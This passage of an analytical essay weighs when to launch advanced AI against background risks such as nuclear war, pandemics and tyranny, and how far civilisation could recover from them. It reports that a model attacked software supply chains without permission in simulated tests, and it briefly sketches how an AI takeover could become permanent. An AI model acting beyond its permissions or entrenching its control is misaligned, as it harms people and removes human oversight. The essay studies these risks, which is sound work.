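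Superforecasters predicted the laboratory trial better than virologists did. They expected 16 percent of the novices with chatbots to complete the main tasks, while virologists expected 40 percent, and only 5 percent did. The 15 respondents who predicted the trial best also gave a lower chance of a large outbreak, 0.1 percent after seeing the results. This is some reason to lean toward the lower estimates, but Parry and colleagues caution that the samples were small, and predicting a trial with 153 participants is very different from predicting human extinction.

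### From the estimates to a launch date

The table applies the launch rule to five of these estimates, with the transition risk starting at 20 percent and falling by 10 percent a year as before. The tournament rows add up the medians for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and natural pathogens, which gives only a rough total.

| What counts as a final loss | Whose estimate | Hazard per year | Launch threshold | Best wait |
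|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0011% | 0.011% | 75 years |
| Extinction | Tournament experts | 0.02% | 0.2% | 46 years |
| Existential catastrophe other than from AI | Ord | 0.09% | 0.9% | 31 years |
| Death of over 10% of humanity | Tournament experts | 0.16% | 1.5% | 26 years |
| Any nuclear war | Rethink Priorities | 1.1% | 9.9% | 7 years |

The threshold varies by a factor of about 900. Disagreement between experts and superforecasters about extinction accounts for a factor of 18. The choice of what to count matters as much or more. The same experts' hazard is eight times higher for the death of a tenth of humanity than for extinction. The last two rows treat every such disaster as unrecoverable, which overstates the hazard unless recovery is very unlikely.

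Even a large error in estimating the hazard lowers the chance of success less than ignoring the transition risk does. Suppose the true hazard is 0.1 percent a year, so that the best wait is 30 years and gives a 96.1 percent chance of success. Someone who used the lowest estimate and waited 75 years would have a 92.8 percent chance, and someone who used the highest and waited 7 years would have an 89.5 percent chance. Launching at once would give an 80 percent chance.

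These results depend on safety research making steady progress. At a background hazard of 1.1 percent a year, delay is worthwhile only if research lowers the transition risk by more than 4.4 percent a year. If the background hazard is instead the tournament experts' figure for extinction, lowering the transition risk by 0.08 percent a year would be enough.

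## Which background catastrophes are permanent

The highest hazard in the last table, 1.1 percent a year, is based on treating every nuclear war as unrecoverable. On the impersonal view this is a mistake, because a world that recovers from a war can still build advanced AI and have nearly all of its future ahead of it. Even a recovery that took 10,000 years would take up only a hundred-thousandth of a billion-year future.

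The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 percent of people, because all future generations would be lost too. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* gives this as a reason to study recovery. If Parfit was right, it matters a great deal whether the last 1 percent could rebuild.

### Counting only final losses

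On the impersonal view, the hazard that belongs in the launch rule is

hazard = yearly chance of the catastrophe × chance of never recovering from it

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, and civilisation never recovers from 2 percent of them. The chance of a permanent catastrophe is 0.02 percent a year. In the running example, counting only permanent catastrophes lowers the launch threshold from 9 percent to 0.2 percent and lengthens the best wait from 8 years to 46. A government that treated every catastrophe as permanent would launch 38 years too early, with a 90.8 percent chance of success instead of 98.9 percent.

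The 2 percent is only an illustration. If civilisation failed to recover in 20 percent of cases, the best wait would be 23 years, and at 50 percent it would be 14. Because the chance of a catastrophe is multiplied by the chance of not recovering from it, a tenfold error in either has the same effect.

### How many people a nuclear war would leave

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Xia and colleagues (2022) combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how many people would starve in a nuclear winter. In their largest scenario, a war between Russia and the United States with its allies, the explosions kill 360 million people. More than 5 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model then starve by the end of the second year, and harvests keep falling until they provide about a tenth of their normal calories. In their smallest scenario, a war between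 India and Pakistan with 100 weapons, about 255 million people starve.

These figures are for a scenario in which countries stop trading food and adapt only a little. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, contrasts them with a model by Rivers and colleagues (2024) in which trade continues and countries adapt quickly. In that model, many and possibly all of the famine deaths are preventable. People could move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed and grow protein in bioreactors. Jehn thinks the main obstacle is getting countries to cooperate, since governments facing a shortage tend to ban food exports.

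Researchers also disagree about how cold it would get. A nuclear winter requires firestorms that lift soot high into the atmosphere, and estimates of how well modern cities burn imply anything from no nuclear winter to a certain one. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory found much milder effects, but other researchers can't easily get the data and code to check its results. Many of the studies that predict severe effects share the same climate data. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as still divided after a review that Congress ordered. That review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found relatively large uncertainty about fires, their emissions, and how people would respond.

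All of this matters a great deal for the death toll, but less for whether the loss would be permanent. Even the worst of Xia's scenarios leaves about a billion people alive, and the cooling lasts about a decade. The main gap in the research is the long term, since most simulations stop after 15 to 20 years and there is little modern work on what would happen to ecosystems.

### How few survivors would be too few

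The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked how many people would have to die before the survivors were likely to die out as well. Rodriguez thinks extinction within a generation is exceedingly unlikely if half of humanity dies and infrastructure survives, and very unlikely if 90 percent die and a nuclear winter follows. Even if 99.99 percent die, leaving 800,000 people, Rodriguez considers extinction fairly unlikely. Rodriguez's estimate of the odds passes 50 percent between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

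Several facts support this optimism. Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Leftover food and goods would keep other survivors alive for a year to a decade while they learned to feed themselves. A population of 100 to 1,000 might be enough to repopulate the Earth.

Survivors would also be scattered. Suppose that 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

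The argument is weakest in assuming that the groups' fates are independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. A pathogen that reached every group, or a climate in which nobody could farm, would threaten them all at once. If there were a 5 percent chance of something that killed every group, extinction would be at least 5 percent likely, however many groups there were. Survival skills are also more local than they seem. The Franklin expedition's more than 100 well-supplied explorers all died after being stranded in a part of the Arctic where the Inuit had hunted for millennia.

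### Whether the survivors would rebuild

Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, which summarises a chapter of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues from past recoveries that humanity would probably recover even from the loss of 99 percent of its people. The Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity, and Europe's population returned to its earlier level within about two centuries. Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb. The city of Rome took much longer to regain its population, about 1,400 years.

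Historical cases of recovery are encouraging but not very similar to a global collapse. No known catastrophe has killed more than 20 percent of the world's population, so large parts of the world were always still working. Radiocarbon records of populations over the last 30,000 years show that most regional declines lasted 100 to 500 years. Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster, but the modern world has little experience of them.

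If survivors fell back to hunting and gathering, recovery would take about 5,000 years at the historical pace. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East. Societies then typically needed about 2,500 years to reach pre-industrial complexity, and industrialisation took perhaps 500 more.

Rodriguez expects recovery to go faster, because survivors would have books, tools and machines to copy. Her best-case range is 100 to 3,700 years, and her pessimistic range is 1,000 to 33,000. She puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 percent, assuming that only natural disasters could prevent it, at a rate of 1 in 870,000 a year.

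This range makes a 2 percent chance of no recovery roughly reasonable, but it depends on an optimistic assumption about natural risk. With the more secure upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 33,000 years could be as low as 68 percent. Small, weakened populations might face even higher risks. The calculation also leaves out the chance that people survive but never industrialise again. Rodriguez later came to think this more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

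Farming is the less worrying step, because people invented it independently in several places. The Industrial Revolution happened only once, and historians still debate why it began in Britain. Survivors would at least know that engines and electricity were possible, and discovering that may be much of the difficulty in inventing them. But knowledge can disappear in small, isolated populations. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, its people gradually lost their bone tools and stopped eating fish.

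A society rebuilding after a collapse might have less fuel than the first industrial societies did. Early industry ran largely on coal near the surface, and A Happier World warns that a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it. But in 2010, the world's surface coal reserves still held about 7,800 exajoules, slightly more than all the fossil fuel energy that people used between 1800 and 1980. A single mine in Wyoming holds about half as much energy as the whole world used from 1800 to 1850. A lack of coal therefore probably wouldn't prevent recovery from a collapse today, but the risk grows with each decade of mining and with each further collapse. Metals are less of a problem, since much of what people have mined would remain in the ruins, already refined.

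### Recovering to a worse position

Haydn Belfield, who wrote a book chapter on collapse and recovery, thinks extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world. Those systems might be much worse than today's. If that world then built advanced AI, its values could shape the rest of the future.

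The hazard formula has to change to include this. Instead of the chance of never recovering, it needs the share of the future's expected value that the catastrophe destroys:

share lost = 1 − (chance of recovery × value of a recovered world's prospects, relative to ours)

If 98 percent of catastrophes end in recovery but the recovered world's prospects are 10 percent worse than ours, the expected loss from a catastrophe is 11.8 percent of our prospects rather than 2 percent. Modest doubt about how good a recovered world would be can therefore matter more than the risk of never recovering.

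Trammell and Aschenbrenner give another reason to expect worse prospects. If a disaster returned the world to its 1924 condition, the yearly risk might be lower for a while, but humanity would largely have to face the same dangers again, including nuclear standoffs, heavily polluting industrialisation and the hazards of biotechnology. They argue that enough repetitions would presumably make a catastrophe inevitable.

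That conclusion holds only if humanity keeps falling back. Suppose that each attempt to get through the century has a 5 percent chance of ending in permanent catastrophe, a 20 percent chance of ending in another reset and a 75 percent chance of reaching today's technology again. If humanity tries again after every reset, the total chance of permanent catastrophe is 5/(5 + 75), or 6.25 percent. One reset would therefore do serious harm, but humanity would probably recover.

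However, the odds might get worse with each attempt, both because resources run down and because a collapse would be evidence that civilisations like ours are fragile. MacAskill gives an example in which someone is 90 percent confident that the chance of collapse in the century after reaching our level of technology is 1 percent, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 40 percent. Before any collapse, this person puts the probability of one at about 5 percent. After one has happened, they put the probability of a second at about 33 percent.

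The table shows how these considerations change the running example if a catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. Each row after the second adds a loss to the row above it.

| What the catastrophe costs | Share of the future lost | Hazard per year | Launch threshold | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 1% | 9.1% | 8 years |
| 2% chance of never recovering | 2% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 46 years |
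| Also a 6.25% risk from repeating the century | 8% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 32 years |
| Also a 10% loss from worse values | 17% | 0.17% | 1.7% | 25 years |

The two objections together remove 21 of the 38 years that the discount for recovery had added. Both added losses are guesses, and the one for values could be a gain. A society that remembered a nuclear war might be more careful with dangerous technology than ours is. Someone who thinks our prospects are poor might expect a recovered world to do better, in which case the risk of a recoverable catastrophe would be no reason to hurry.

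### The people it kills

On the person-affecting view, a catastrophe is permanent for everyone who dies in it, whatever happens to civilisation afterwards. A 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills half of humanity adds about 0.5 percentage points to an average person's yearly chance of death.

Survivors of a collapse could lose almost as much as those it kills, because they might miss the longer lives that advanced AI could bring. Bostrom assumes that people would live about 1,400 more years on average after a successful launch, compared with 40 without one. If rebuilding takes centuries, nobody alive at the collapse will live to benefit. A collapse that is 2 percent as bad as extinction on the impersonal view may therefore be nearly as bad as extinction on the person-affecting view, so two people who agree about every probability could disagree by a factor of almost 50 about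 how bad the hazard is.

### Tyranny

A worldwide tyranny that never ended would also be an absorbing catastrophe, even if it killed nobody.

Most tyrannies would eventually fall. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year survives for a century on average, and has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. Such a regime would be terrible for the people living under it, but on the impersonal view it is mostly a delay. A tyranny could be permanent only if its yearly chance of falling shrank toward zero. A world government might meet this condition, because it would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and might use surveillance to stop opposition from organising. It might also build advanced AI to enforce its values after its founders had died.

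The weighting works as before, but also includes the chance that a regime is permanent. Suppose the yearly chance of a global tyranny is 0.1 percent, a tenth of such regimes would be permanent, and a permanent one would destroy 90 percent of the future's value. The weighted hazard is 0.009 percent a year, almost half the 0.02 percent from recoverable disasters in the example above. This figure covers only tyrannies that could arise without advanced AI, for instance from the enforcement of a pause. A regime that became permanent by launching advanced AI counts toward the transition risk.

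### AI catastrophes that are not final

Binder's model and Bostrom's both assume that a failed launch kills everyone. But if we discount background catastrophes for the chance of recovery, we should do the same for AI catastrophes. An AI system might kill millions of people before its operators shut it down. Or it might seize power while it still depended on people to run power stations and chip factories, and then lose control.

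Suppose that only half of AI catastrophes would be permanent and that humanity would fully recover from the rest. The transition risk of permanent catastrophe is then 10 percent today rather than 20. With a background hazard of 0.02 percent a year, the best wait falls from 46 years to 39. If only 2 percent of AI catastrophes were permanent, the same share as for background catastrophes, the best wait would fall to 7 years, about the same as when both kinds count in full. The case for waiting much longer than that depends on AI catastrophes being permanent far more often than wars and pandemics are.

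There is good reason to think an AI takeover would be permanent. Soot settles and epidemics end, but an AI system that had taken control could defend its position and grow stronger while humanity grew weaker. This argument is strongest for systems much more capable than people and weaker for a system that fails early. It also lacks the kind of historical evidence that exists for plagues and famines.

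A takeover could also be permanent without being lethal. If AI systems ruled forever but left people alive and comfortable, humanity's loss of control over its future would still be a catastrophe on the impersonal view, unless what the AI systems built was valuable in itself. On the person-affecting view, it might not be a catastrophe for people alive today, who could even live longer thanks to the AI's medicine. If a quarter of takeovers went this way, a 20 percent transition risk would count as only 15 percent on that view.

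## Risk during a long period of powerful AI

The launch rule is simplest when the background hazard is constant, meaning that the world stays equally dangerous however long humanity waits. But a delay starting now would hold the world at its present level of AI, which brings its own dangers. People can use AI to attack computer networks or help make biological weapons, rival states may fight over it, and the models may do things their makers did not intend. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some dangers like these will arrive before any well-aligned superintelligence exists to help with them.

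If these dangers doubled the annual hazard in the running example from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the best wait would fall from 30 years to 23.

### Where development stops

The risk from waiting depends on the hazard multiplied by the length of the wait, so the level of AI at which development stops matters as much as how long it stops. The table shows the effect of a higher hazard in the running example.

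| Hazard while waiting, per year | Risk from a ten-year stop | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 2.0% | 23 years | 93.6% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 14 years | 88.6% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 2.5% | 22.1% | none | 80.0% |

At the start of Gan's 18-month scenario, the models already in use add about 0.002 a month to the cumulative hazard, or 2.4 percent a year, which is close to the last row of the table. In the running example, a constant hazard of that size would cut the best wait to four months. Gan still finds a pause worthwhile at that point, because safety research removes hazard much faster than the models in use add it. A high interim hazard is a reason to launch early only if safety research is slow by comparison.

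The level also changes quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks it by the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete 80 percent of the time. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, stopping a year later would leave the world with models that can handle tasks nearly six times as long. Stopping earlier would make the wait safer, though researchers might learn less from weaker models.

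### Attacks on computers

The clearest recent change is in hacking. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had designed with many standard defences. The designers had planted no way in, unlike in some earlier tests (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its completed attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

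The test conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI applies in public use, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. The network was also smaller than most real ones. However, AISI calls the results a lower bound on what the models can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

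Even with these limits, stopping in July would have left the world in a noticeably different position from stopping in November. OpenAI (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in the company's safety framework.

Some of the danger comes from models acting without instructions. In September, AISI found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means.

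Criminals and hostile states are using AI too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster and more cheaply. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC warns that AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure are likely within two years.

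It is much less clear how much any of this raises the hazard in the launch rule. An attack that shut down power stations and hospitals could kill many people, but civilisation would almost certainly recover. If such a disaster had a 10 percent chance each year and destroyed 1 percent of the future's expected value, it would add 0.1 percent a year to the hazard, doubling it in the running example. Both numbers look high for cyberattacks alone. Hacking may matter more as a way to cause other catastrophes, for example by letting someone steal a dangerous AI model or making a government believe it is under nuclear attack.

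### Help with biological weapons

Engineered pathogens could cause a permanent catastrophe more directly, and the evidence about AI's contribution is mixed. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments. A leading model had already matched such a team by the time the study appeared.

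In the 2026 survey by Parry and colleagues, however, participants knew that such models existed and still gave a median estimate no higher than the earlier study's starting figure. The laboratory trial's results lowered that estimate. The fivefold rise may therefore have been too pessimistic, although the two surveys asked different people about slightly different events. The trial is also limited evidence, because it tested novices using chatbots from mid-2025, which are much weaker than today's models, and a trained biologist might gain more from AI than a beginner.

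Suppose AI did make engineered pandemics five times as likely, including those that cause extinction. The experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens at about 0.013 percent a year, so a fivefold rise would add about 0.05 percent a year. In the running example, this would shorten the best wait from 30 years to 26. The superforecasters' estimate was a hundred times lower, so the same rise would shorten the wait by less than a month. The old disagreement about how often a pandemic would end in extinction therefore affects the best wait far more than the disagreement about how much AI adds to the risk.

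Even the assumption that both risks rise by the same factor is doubtful. AI that helps beginners may mostly add small, clumsy attacks, while AI that helps experts design new pathogens could add fewer but much worse ones.

### A pause does not freeze access

Even if the leading companies stopped training stronger models tomorrow, more people would still gain access to the abilities of today's best models. The main reason is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot take them back or monitor how people use them.

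Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, put their lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). AISI measured lags of six to ten months in 2025. Its newer range is four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, which adds that users can easily bypass the models' safeguards because nobody controls access. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models in general ability.

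OpenAI offers the version of GPT-6.2 with fewer restrictions on hacking only to security professionals it has approved. If other developers kept their present pace during a pause, anyone might be able to download a model with similar abilities by mid-2027. The hazard would then rise during the first months of the pause, even though the best models had not improved.

That date is uncertain. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in hacking ability. Developers who learn from the leading models might also slow down once those models stopped improving. A pause that covered open-weight developers would slow the spread further, but people would keep the copies they had already downloaded, and computers would keep getting cheaper. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until consumer hardware can run dangerous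 models, at which point nobody could enforce it.

If the wait lasts decades, a six-month delay in the spread of dangerous abilities hardly matters. The launch rule should therefore use the hazard the world would face once today's best abilities were widely available. Past records of misuse may understate that hazard, because most of them come from a time when access was more limited.

### Fear of a rival's breakthrough

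The prospect of advanced AI could also make war more likely before anyone builds it. A government that expects a rival to gain an overwhelming advantage may prefer to fight while it still can. Suppose the government thinks that a war now would leave it with half of what it values, and that a rival's breakthrough would leave it with nothing. It would then do better to fight if it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 50 percent. If the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and war would leave the government with only 5 percent of what it values, the chance would have to be above 95 percent. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes a preventive war much less attractive, but it works less well if leaders are sure that they are about to lose everything.

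A pause could reduce this fear by making a breakthrough less likely. It could also prolong the fear, because the rivals would remain close to advanced AI for years, each wondering whether the other had a secret programme. Bostrom warns that an agreement to pause might lead to conflict if some countries accused others of cheating. A pause that exempted military projects could be worse, because it would move the work into programmes that are less open and more focused on destructive uses. A pause is therefore much more likely to lower the risk of war if each side can check what the other is doing.

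Nobody has measured how much rivalry over AI adds to the risk of war, but earlier forecasts give a sense of scale. Suppose a crisis over AI tripled the risk of nuclear catastrophe, as forecasters expected fighting between Russia and NATO to do. Based on the tournament experts' estimate for a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, this would add 0.22 percentage points to the annual risk. If such a war counts as a total loss, the best wait in the running example falls from 30 years to 19. If only extinction counts, tripling the risk adds 0.014 percentage points a year, and the best wait is 29 years.

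### A hazard that rises and then falls

Present AI also helps people defend themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. The model took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so the discovery did no damage, and it may have prevented serious damage later.

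A closer call came in October, when security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites. Its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, but word had leaked early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

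If AI stopped improving, defenders would have a better chance of catching up with attackers. A given model can find only so many flaws in a given program, and once people have fixed them, the model is much less useful to an attacker. When models keep improving, each new one may find flaws that the last one missed. People would still write new programs during a pause, but they could use AI to check them before release.

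Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, is less optimistic. He argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks will probably grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. Martin reports that by September, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates for months without a comparable rise in attacks. The rise in attacks that the NCSC described in November came through old weaknesses that organisations had failed to fix. This suggests that the main obstacle is getting people to install fixes, so more time would help only if they used it to install them.

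Biology is harder to defend than software, because the human body can't be patched with an update. Better detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA would all help, but they take years to put in place. In the 2025 forecasting study, the median expert thought that compulsory DNA checks together with safeguards on AI models would bring the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 1.5 percent back down to 0.4 percent. Open-weight models make the AI safeguards less effective.

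Institutions also need time, and a pause would let governments catch up with the technology they already face. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a twentieth century in which technology changed ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within a day would have been much riskier.

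So the hazard may rise for some years and then fall, which affects the decision differently from a lasting rise. Suppose the hazard in the running example is 0.5 percent a year for the next five years and then returns to 0.1 percent. The best wait is still 30 years, because launching now would mean accepting a 20 percent transition risk to avoid an extra risk of about 2 percent. The temporary rise lowers the chance of success from 96.1 to 94.2 percent.

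If the same dangerous period lay 20 years ahead, it would be better to launch just before it. The transition risk would be 2.7 percent by then, and further waiting could not lower it enough to make up for the extra 2 percent risk from the dangerous period. Launching at year 20 would give a 95.4 percent chance of success, compared with 94.2 percent at year 30. A coming period of danger is therefore a good reason to hurry only when most of the safety work is already done.

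### If deaths double during the wait

Bostrom (2026) uses a model to test how a more dangerous interim period affects the person-affecting view. The model assumes that people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before advanced AI is in use. In one version, this doubles to 1 in 20 once developers can launch but choose to pause.

The table gives the best length for a pause when advanced AI is already available. Safety improves fastest at first, at 70 percent a year for about four months, because researchers can finally study the real system. It then improves by 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

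| Transition risk when the pause starts | Best pause, normal mortality | Best pause, doubled mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 99% | 6.3 years | 5.6 years |

At a starting risk of 20 percent, doubling mortality shortens the pause by more than half. But most of the safety gains come early, so the shorter pause still lowers the transition risk to about 13 percent, compared with about 10 percent for the longer one. At a starting risk of 50 percent, the pause does not change. In both versions, the recommendation is to wait until safety progress drops from 25 to 5 percent a year and then launch.

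Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest and adds that a larger rise in danger would have a larger effect. The doubling is already enormous, since an extra 2.5 percent mortality among eight billion people means 200 million more deaths a year, about three times the current total from all causes. If a pause of several months is still worthwhile despite that increase, then a much smaller rise from hacking or failed biological attacks is a weak reason to skip the pause altogether.

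The result assumes rapid early progress in safety. If safety improved by only 5 percent a year from the start, a few months of waiting would achieve little, and extra deaths would weigh more heavily against it. These pauses are also about as long as the open-weight lag. A pause of six or seven months would end at about the time that today's most restricted hacking abilities became available to everyone, so most of the added danger might come after the pause, when advanced AI could help contain it if the launch had gone well.

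Better medicine could instead lengthen the best pause. If less advanced AI cut mortality almost to that of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause at a starting risk of 50 percent would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, though at 20 percent it would stay at 1.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in mortality is more likely than a sudden fall, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people, while a war or an epidemic can kill millions within months.

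## Whether a successful transition would end the background risk

Launching advanced AI can make up for its own risk only by removing other risks. Binder assumes that an aligned AI, meaning one that acts as people intend, removes all of them and brings humanity to a "win-state". Bostrom makes the slightly weaker claim that superintelligence offers a chance to "eliminate or greatly mitigate the baseline threats". In his model, a successful launch still cuts a person's yearly chance of death from 1 in 40 to 1 in 1,400, a reduction of about 97 percent.

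### When some of the danger remains

Suppose that a successful launch removes only a share f of the background hazard h, and that the rest, (1 − f) × h, continues afterwards. If it continues forever, catastrophe is certain in the end whatever the launch date, so the useful comparison is the chance of surviving to some fixed date T. Humanity has to survive the wait until t, then the launch, and then the remaining T − t years:

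chance of surviving to T = e^(−ht) × (1 − p) × e^(−(1−f)h(T−t))

Rearranging the exponents gives

chance of surviving to T = e^(−(1−f)hT) × e^(−fht) × (1 − p)

The first factor is the same for every launch date. The other two are the original formula with fh in place of h, so the launch threshold becomes

p* = fh / (r + fh)

This makes sense because launching earlier avoids only the part of the hazard that AI removes. The table applies the new threshold to the running example and gives the chance of surviving 1,000 years.

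| Share of hazard removed | Launch threshold | Best wait | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 31 years | 87% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 37 years | 59% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 53 years | 40% |
| None | none | never launch | 37% |

The choice of T doesn't affect the best wait, as long as T is at least about ten years after the launch. Maximising the average number of years that humanity survives gives almost the same threshold, fh / (r + h).

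An error in f, the fraction of the background hazard that AI would remove, changes the launch date only modestly, but it greatly changes how much a launch achieves and can change whether launching is worthwhile at all. Without advanced AI, humanity lasts 1/h years on average, where h is the annual background hazard. If it launches today with transition risk p, it lasts (1 − p) / ((1 − f) × h) years on average, which is longer only if p is less than f. So with a 20 percent transition risk, launching now is better than never launching only if AI would remove more than 20 percent of the background hazard.

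Bostrom's comparison for individual lives has the same form. Because success removes about 97 percent of the danger of dying, launching is worth up to a 97 percent risk of failure. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

### How AI might remove the danger

Bostrom expects superintelligence to help people counter new bioweapons, avoid wars and foresee the consequences of major decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe some possible methods in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. To guard against pandemics, people could install germ-killing ultraviolet lights indoors, stockpile protective equipment and track new pathogens. AI diplomats could help rivals reach agreements that the need for secrecy now prevents. They could share each side's secrets with each other, settle on a deal and then erase everything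 else. Two countries could also program their automated armies to obey a treaty, in a way each side could verify.

AI might also speed up recovery from disasters it failed to prevent. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that once robots can build factories and more robots, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. If it doubled every two years, an economy that had lost 99 percent of its capacity would regain it in about 13 years. In Rodriguez's best case, survivors without such help would take a century to recover. The faster recovery would be possible only if enough robots, power stations and AI systems survived.

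These methods suit some dangers much better than others. In Ord's estimates for this century, engineered pandemics make up about 37 percent of the background risk, while unforeseen and miscellaneous human-made dangers make up about 59 percent. If AI removed 90 percent of the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage but none of the rest, f would be 0.37 and the best wait would be 40 years. If it also removed half of the rest, f would be 0.66 and the best wait would be 34 years. The value of f therefore depends mostly on dangers that nobody can yet describe in much detail.

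### The time of perils

The "time of perils" hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that risk is high now but will later fall to a low level. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the hypothesis is poorly supported. People who think the risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain how humanity will learn to manage these technologies.

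Thorstad finds the usual explanations too weak. One is that humanity will become wiser, for example by uniting and caring about everyone's safety, not just that of each person's own country. But many countries already contain at least 5 percent of the world's population, so uniting would make preventing a global catastrophe at most twenty times as important to their governments, and Thorstad thinks the required change is far larger. Another explanation is that humanity will settle other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and volcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk. A pathogen or hostile AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars too. Thorstad also doubts that growing wealth will buy enough safety.

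These arguments don't address AI, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote as too large a subject for the paper. Larks, a commenter on Harris's *Summary* (2023) of the paper, objected that advanced AI is the main reason most people believe the hypothesis. The objection is fair. If wisdom, space settlement and wealth won't make humanity safe, the case for launching AI depends even more on what AI itself can do.

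In the same discussion, titotal called it wishful thinking to expect AI to reduce all existential risk to almost zero forever. titotal calculated that if AI permanently halved a risk of 20 percent per century, the future's expected value would rise from four times the value of the present century to nine times, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one.

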